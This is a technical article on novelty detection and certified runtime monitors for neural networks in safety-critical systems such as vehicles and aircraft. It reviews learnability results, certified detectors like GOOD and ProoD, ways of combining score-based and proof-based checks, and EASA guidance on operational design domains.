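- **Training on outliers.** They trained a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved the detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits, and reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** A network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines learned this class from cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as novel but often failed on hamsters and mice.
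- **Measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters.** This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though novel inputs do not become any rarer. In the researchers' experiment, more familiar data made detection worse.

The second remedy works if the engineer can collect examples that resemble future novel inputs. This is realistic for a machine that handles a few known kinds of foreign object, but not for a car in traffic.

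### When novelty detection can be learned

Better algorithms and more data cannot remove every obstacle. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied algorithms that see only familiar inputs in training and must return a rule for recognising novel ones. With a single familiar class, the risk of a rule is

(1 − α) · (share of familiar inputs rejected) + α · (share of novel inputs accepted),

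where α is the share of novel inputs in operation. Detection is learnable for a collection of possible situations if one algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk in all of them as the training data grow.

An algorithm generally can't learn to detect novel inputs reliably from familiar ones alone if the two can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and novel ones between 1 and 3. A rule that accepts everything up to 2 accepts half the novel inputs, while one that accepts only inputs up to 1 rejects half the familiar ones. Let α be the weight given to errors on novel inputs, with the remaining weight on familiar ones. When α is 0.1, the first rule has a risk of 0.05 and the second 0.45. When α is 0.9, these numbers are reversed. The training data contain no information about α or the novel inputs, so no algorithm can reliably choose the better rule.

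*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that ruling out overlap between familiar and novel inputs is not enough either, even for algorithms that may use as many training inputs as the distribution requires. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 1 are divided into a trillion cells with tiny gaps between them. In one situation, familiar inputs come from all the cells. In another, they come from a random half of the cells and novel inputs come from the other half. A sample of 1,000 familiar inputs looks much the same in both. An algorithm that accepts cells it has not seen will accept nearly all novel inputs in the second situation, and one that rejects them will reject nearly all new familiar inputs in the first. More data would help with a trillion cells, but the same problem would return with smaller cells.

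Novelty detection becomes learnable if every novel input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input only if no situation consistent with the training data would make it novel. Under the distance assumption, the algorithm accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a training input. These inputs form another union of balls, but this one relies on the assumed gap rather than on a proof about the network.

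If the assumption is true, the rule never accepts a novel input. But the balls it uses, like certified balls, can cover very little of a high-dimensional space, so the rule may need a very large training set to accept most familiar inputs.

Fang and colleagues also proved that suitable neural networks can learn out-of-distribution detection when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10 size. A later article, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so these results are not due only to having to pick a threshold.

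These theorems show that no detection algorithm works in every situation within a broad class. A detector can still work very well in a particular application, especially when novel inputs look very different from familiar ones. But even where detection is learnable, the theory guarantees only a low average rate of mistakes about novelty. The experiments with perfect detectors show how many of the network's errors can remain even when the detector makes no such mistakes.

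### Densities depend on how data are stored

Scores based on probability density have another weakness, because density depends on the units and scales in which a device records its data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a monitor can fail for this reason even if it uses the exact true density.

Take a sensor whose reading x lies between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. A second device might store g(x) instead, where g is an increasing function, so that anyone can recover x and no information is lost. The density of the stored value is then

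p(x) / g′(x),

because the density falls where g spreads readings apart and rises where it pushes them together. The last column of the table shows which readings a monitor rejects if it treats the 5% with the lowest density as novel.

| Stored value | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Rejected readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | no reading stands out |
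| x³ | 6.7 | 0.74 | x above 0.97 |

Recording the sensor reading as x³ instead of x makes the monitor reject the opposite end of the scale, although neither the sensor nor the world has changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that choosing how to store the data can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. With two or more coordinates, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a typical and an atypical point without changing the overall distribution. Tests for the typical set have the same weakness. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives more numerical examples in which a change of coordinates makes density-based detection fail.

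Camera makers and file formats apply such transformations for reasons unrelated to monitoring, though Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that no engineer would choose a format to confuse her own monitor. Raw pixel values are an equally arbitrary choice. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, nearly all pixels are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The dark pixels are spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times as large as the white pixels are, so both have the same density. A density score therefore gives white pixels the same score as dark ones, and flags only a rare shade of dark grey that a person would hardly notice.

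A membership test does not have this problem. If an engineer uses a function g to convert both the input x and the certified set to the new format, x lies in the old set exactly when g(x) lies in the new one.

Comparing two densities also removes the dependence on format. If q is the density of novel inputs, the ratio q(x)/p(x) stays the same when the format changes, because g′(x) divides both densities. The ratio and the share of novel inputs together determine the probability that x is novel, but the engineer has to guess q.

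An example from Li and colleagues shows how much this guess matters. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel inputs follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. Using the exact density of the familiar inputs as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A wrong model that places the mean of the familiar inputs at −10 gives 92.1%, because its score increases with x over the relevant range. If the novel inputs have mean −2 instead, the exact density still gives 85.5%, but the wrong model gives only 7.9%. A better model of familiar data therefore does not always detect novel data better, and whether a shortcut helps depends on inputs the engineer has not seen.

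### When the guarantee is worth less than the score

The membership test is not the better choice for every system, because it establishes only P, and P may be a weak property. A proof that a steering command never exceeds 30 degrees does not rule out a 20-degree command that steers the vehicle into a wall. Likewise, local robustness does not rule out a wrong answer that stays the same under small changes to the input. An estimate that 1% of accepted answers are wrong is less certain than a proof, but it concerns the errors the engineer wants to avoid.

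A set test may also reject nearly every input, as it does for images, and the system's safety then depends on the fallback. Suppose the network in the million-input example has a certified set that contains only 0.1% of inputs, and its answers on that set are always correct. The table compares the whole system's failure rate with two different fallbacks, assuming that each fallback fails equally often on every kind of input.

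| Monitor | Fallback fails on 3% of inputs | Fallback fails on 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49% | 1.49% |
| Novelty score | 1.17% | 1.00% |
| Set test | 3.00% | 0.10% |

With the poor fallback, the system fails twice as often with the set test as with no monitor, even though every network answer the test accepts is correct. With the good fallback, the set test is by far the safest option, but the system hardly uses the network. The figures for the novelty score are averages that could get much worse if conditions changed. The figures for the set test also depend on conditions, because the proof does not cover the fallback's failures on the inputs it receives.

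A proof about a network usually does not address whether the input is accurate. If a distance sensor freezes at 80 metres, the reading may lie well inside the certified set while the car approaches a wall. The membership test correctly accepts the reading, since the network's output is acceptable for an obstacle 80 metres away. A novelty score fitted on sequences of readings could detect that the value has stopped fluctuating.

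Ferreira and colleagues list many conditions of this kind, including defective pixels, snow, fog and darkness. They also include familiar objects in unusual forms, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images show only summer clothes. Nobody can define in advance a set that covers all of these, but a novelty score can react to some of them without such a definition. A high score can warn an engineer that the sensors or surroundings no longer match the assumptions of the proof, although it does not show that the network is wrong.

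## Novelty scores with proofs, and monitors that use both checks

Researchers have proved some properties of novelty scores, mainly to protect monitors from attack. Suppose a classifier is trained on only the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and its monitor rejects a photograph of a chimpanzee because the maximum softmax probability is low. An attacker may be able to change the pixel values slightly so that the classifier assigns a high probability to "dog" and the monitor accepts the image. A certified detector comes with a proof that no change up to a given size can do this.

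### Interval bounds on the confidence

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced a training method called GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection). The proof for an unfamiliar image has four steps:

1. Let every pixel value vary by up to ε, which gives a range for each input.
2. Compute a range for each neuron, layer by layer. The upper limit uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. The lower limit does the reverse.
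3. In the last layer, compute an upper limit Dₖᵢ for each difference fₖ − fᵢ between two logits.
4. Conclude that the softmax probability of class k is at most 1 / (exp(−Dₖ₁) + … + exp(−Dₖₘ)) throughout the ball.

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, this limit is 1/(1 + 9/e), or 23%, and the lowest possible confidence is 10%. For one image of a chimpanzee, Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the confidence stays below 22.7% within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, which lets each pixel value change by up to about two and a half grey levels.

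Interval bounds are too loose to prove much about an ordinary network, so GOOD includes them in training. The network learns to classify familiar images correctly and to keep the upper limit on its confidence low around images from a large, varied collection. Some of these images show objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, and enforcing low confidence around all of them makes the network unsure about familiar images too. A variant, GOOD80, enforces low confidence only around the 80% of images in each batch where this is easiest.

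The researchers measure success by the guaranteed AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image receives higher confidence than the proved upper limit for a random unfamiliar one. A network without a proof scores zero. A house-number classifier scored 97.3% against CIFAR-100 photographs at a radius of 0.03, and its accuracy of 96.3% was no worse than with ordinary training.

Guarantees were much weaker where the two kinds of image are alike. A digit classifier trained without letters separated digits from letters with an ordinary AUROC of 99.0%. But its guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3% at a radius of 0.3, which allows changes large enough to considerably alter a letter's appearance.

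### Separating the classifier from the proof

GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, because interval bounds become looser with each layer. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this restriction with a second, smaller network. Their method, ProoD, trains this network to estimate the probability q(x) that an image is familiar, and combines it with the classifier's softmax output cᵢ(x):

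pᵢ(x) = q(x) · cᵢ(x) + (1 − q(x)) / m.

If q(x) is close to zero, every class gets a probability close to 1/m, whatever the classifier computes. Since cᵢ(x) is at most 1,

pᵢ(x) ≤ 1/m + (1 − 1/m) · q(x).

A proof about q is therefore enough to bound the confidence, whatever the classifier's architecture. With ten classes, if interval bounds show that q stays below 0.2 in a ball, the confidence stays below 28% there.

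ProoD also addresses the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. The small network's output weights are all negative, and the neurons in its last hidden layer can't have negative values. The proof assumes that at least one of these neurons keeps growing as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction. In that case, q approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/m. The researchers searched for directions in which no such neuron keeps growing and found none.

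The table shows their comparison for CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 0.01. Each pair gives the ordinary AUROC and the guaranteed one.

| Training method | Accuracy | Against CIFAR-100 | Against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 90.0% / 0% | 93.8% / 0% |
| With unfamiliar images, no proof | 95.5% | 96.1% / 0% | 99.2% / 0% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 87.2% / 42.5% | 94.2% / 37.5% |
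| GOOD on all unfamiliar images | 90.1% | 70.7% / 54.5% | 74.9% / 56.3% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 96.0% / 41.9% | 99.5% / 48.8% |

ProoD provides its guarantees with almost no loss of accuracy or ordinary detection performance. GOOD's lower accuracy comes mostly from its restricted architecture, since ordinary training of the same architecture also reached only 90.1% accuracy in tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

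### What remains after choosing a threshold

The guarantees almost disappear once a monitor uses a threshold to accept or reject inputs. Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD models with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. The CIFAR-10 model accepted 48.0% of 1,000 unmodified CIFAR-100 images. Only one of those images (0.1%) had a proof that the model would reject every slightly changed version of it, and no house-number image had such a proof.

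Better proofs would not help much, because attacks succeeded on 99.7% of the CIFAR-100 images and all the house numbers. The attacks succeed because of an adjustment that protects ordinary detection performance. After training the small network, the researchers multiply the odds that an image is familiar by e³, or about 20. This raises a limit of 0.5 on q to 0.95, and the limit on the confidence from 55% to 96%. Many familiar images have even higher confidence, which keeps the guaranteed AUROC well above zero. But the threshold has to be low enough for 95% of familiar images to pass, so it is usually below the proved limit.

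The small network gives stronger guarantees on its own. In a test with animals as the familiar images, it provably rejected about a third of the pictures of flowers, aircraft and cars under all small changes. But it accepted more than half of the unmodified pictures, whereas the combined model accepted at most 18.5%. A monitor that requires both to accept an image would keep the small network's proofs and accept no more unmodified pictures than the combined model does. At least 90% of familiar images would still pass, because each check rejects 5% of them.

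### Later detectors

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certify ℓ2 balls for any classifier without retraining it. Methods of this kind extend randomized smoothing by cleaning the noisy copies of an image with a diffusion model before classifying them. They average the classifier's outputs, and a standard result limits how fast this average can change. If the average confidence is p and the noise has standard deviation σ, then within distance r it is at most

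Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An average of 30% can rise to at most 49% within half a standard deviation. The monitor has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so such certificates hold only with high probability. Franco and colleagues report an average improvement of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 over earlier approaches, across all their detection measures.

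Other detectors resist attacks in tests but have no proof. *HALO* (2025) adapts a training method for robust classifiers to novelty detection and reports better results than earlier methods on several data sets and under several kinds of attack. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, which needs no retraining. ROSS adds noise to several copies of an input and computes a familiarity score for each copy. It then takes the median of these scores and their median absolute deviation, which measures how widely they vary.

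Let M be the median, D the deviation, t a value that 95% of familiar inputs exceed, and λ a constant. The final score, which is higher for more familiar inputs, is

min(t, M) + max(0, M − t) · (1 + λ/D).

With t = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, an input with median 0.8 and deviation 0.02 scores 1.8, but only 1.0 if the deviation is 0.1. Inputs with a median below t get no bonus for stability, because some very unfamiliar inputs have stable but low scores. ROSS improved the AUROC under attack by up to 40 percentage points over earlier methods. Stoica and colleagues describe its resistance to attack as empirical.

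A detector that resists the attacks it was tested on can still fail against stronger ones. According to Meinke and colleagues, the developers of ATOM, an earlier detector, had claimed a nearly perfect AUROC under attack. Stronger attacks reduced the AUROC to 8.6% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, using changes only a third as large as those ATOM was trained to resist.

### What the certificates leave out

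A certificate for an unfamiliar image z proves that the monitor rejects every input in a small ball around z, so the ball is a certified set for the property "the monitor rejects". Such certificates would guarantee that the network satisfies the required property P on accepted inputs only if every input on which it violates P lay in such a ball. Nobody has shown this, and the balls contain hardly any new images. The certificates also don't cover the network's errors on familiar images.

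During operation, the monitor receives only the current image and has no way to detect whether an attacker has changed it. The engineer therefore computes certificates for test images in advance and reports how many succeed. Each certificate is a proof, but the success rate on test images only estimates the rate for future unfamiliar images. GOOD and ProoD make the score more stable under attack, but they do not establish the premise that accepted inputs satisfy P.

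### Requiring both checks or either one

A set test used alongside the score can supply that premise, depending on how the monitor combines them. Let C be the certified set and A the set of inputs the score accepts. If the monitor requires both checks to accept, every accepted input lies in C and has the property. If it requires only one to accept, it also accepts inputs in A that lie outside C, where the property has not been proved.

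Suppose C contains 60% of the inputs in operation, the score accepts 95%, and the two results are independent. The table gives shares of all inputs.

| The network acts if | Accepted | Accepted and covered by the proof | Sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| the set test accepts | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| the score accepts | 95% | 57% | 5% |
| both accept | 57% | 57% | 43% |
| either accepts | 98% | 60% | 2% |

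Under the "either" rule, the network handles 38% of inputs without a proof. The two checks' results are unlikely to be exactly independent, since engineers often verify regions with plenty of training data. Without assuming independence, "both" accepts between 55% and 60% of inputs, and "either" accepts between 95% and 100%.

The choice between the set test alone and the "either" rule depends only on whether the network or the fallback should handle that 38% of inputs. If the network fails on 2% of them and the fallback on 5%, giving them to the network reduces failures from 1.9% to 0.76% of all inputs. If the fallback fails on only 0.1% of them, the network causes 20 times as many failures as the fallback would. The network's 2% is an average from tests and isn't guaranteed.

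The "both" rule instead rejects another 3% of inputs, although the network provably has property P on all of them. These rejections are all false alarms by the definition used here, but they may still be worthwhile if P is weak or a sensor may have failed. However, the rule only guarantees the network's outputs, and the extra rejections can make the whole system less safe if the fallback is poor.

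### Using the score without changing what the monitor accepts

Even if only the set test decides when the network may act, the score can help choose between fallbacks after the test rejects an input. A vehicle might slow down gradually if the image looks familiar and stop if it doesn't. If engineers have verified both manoeuvres for the current state, an incorrect score can't invalidate the safety proof.

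Engineers can also use the score to decide what to verify next. In the example, 38 of every 40 inputs outside C have low novelty scores. A recorded input with a low score and many similar inputs is a good centre for a new box, because a proof there could increase coverage. A high score can help engineers find a rare situation that needs a fallback. Poor choices waste verification time, but a region is still added to the certified set only if verification succeeds.

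A monitor that would otherwise run a verifier on every input can first compute the novelty score, which takes little computation, and send very unfamiliar inputs straight to the fallback. It still accepts an input only after a successful proof, and it can use the time saved to verify inputs that are more likely to pass.

Inside C, a high novelty score can trigger a warning or a recording while the network stays in control. The proof still covers the network's output while an engineer investigates.

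### Applying the checks to different parts of a system

The two checks can examine different data. A camera image has too many dimensions for certified boxes to be useful, but a perception network can convert it into a few quantities, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The monitor can test these quantities against a verified condition and compute a novelty score for the original image.

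In the earlier car example, holding a speed of 20 metres per second required a gap of more than 25 metres. If the camera system can misjudge the gap by up to two metres, the monitor has to require an estimated gap of more than 27 metres. The proof then applies whenever the error is within two metres. Engineers usually have to estimate from labelled images how often this is true, and a high novelty score can indicate that the current image differs from those. The margin doesn't help if the camera system misses the other car entirely.

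*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for vehicles, drones and robots that use large pretrained networks. These networks help build a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects, their positions and their relations. Verification determines which conditions this description must satisfy, and testing calibrates thresholds for quantities such as uncertainty. A monitor in a Simplex architecture applies both the conditions and the thresholds. As uncertainty rises, the monitor can tighten the permitted conditions, block individual actions or hand control to a verified safe controller.

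Zheng and colleagues state that a threshold estimated from tests is not a formal guarantee. They also warn against merging proofs, statistics and simulation results into a single confidence score. A change in operating conditions may invalidate a threshold's calibration without affecting a proof about the controller. With a single score, an engineer could not tell whether the calibration or the proof had failed.

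They acknowledge that the world model may be wrong. If it leaves out a pedestrian, the system can reason correctly about an inaccurate scene. They therefore want perception components to report their uncertainty, the evidence for each statement and the conditions under which it holds. The monitor could then treat a doubtful object as unknown, but only if the perception component detects its own uncertainty.

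This is a research agenda, not a tested system. Zheng and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure how well monitors work and whether interventions keep the complete system safe. Prebet and colleagues report such measurements for their car monitor from simulated drives, but the monitor used only verified conditions and no learned novelty detector.

### Operating ranges in aviation guidance

Aviation regulators also want developers to specify where a network should work. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe the guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing. It distinguishes two descriptions:

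- The operational domain covers the conditions in which the whole system should work, including its limitations and assumptions.
- The operational design domain (ODD) covers the conditions in which the part containing the network should work. It is more detailed, and developers have to trace its parameters to those of the operational domain where applicable.

The ODD contains both ranges and distributions of parameters. Developers use it to check whether the training data are complete and representative, and to define how the network component should behave on out-of-distribution inputs. The scenarios that describe the system's use must also include situations outside its intended conditions, to show its limitations and fallbacks.

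A monitor can test exactly whether an input is within an ODD's ranges. If the ODD permits altitudes up to 40,000 feet and speeds up to 500 knots, the test takes a few comparisons. The box defined by these ranges is not a certified set without a proof about the network. The distributions of altitude and speed contain further information. An altitude of 39,000 feet passes the range test even if hardly any training examples were above 35,000, and a high altitude combined with a low speed may never have occurred in the data. A novelty score could flag both cases.

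As Werner and colleagues describe it, EASA's guidance sets objectives but does not prescribe tools or methods for meeting them, so it leaves open how to combine the two checks. They propose a tabular format for the operating conditions and apply it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables. EASA requires the objectives they address to be met, but meeting them is not enough for a complete safety argument.

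In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that no certification process for AI-based systems in aviation was available. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE were preparing one as ED-324 and ARP6983, with first publication expected later that year. The drafts use a similar concept of the ODD.
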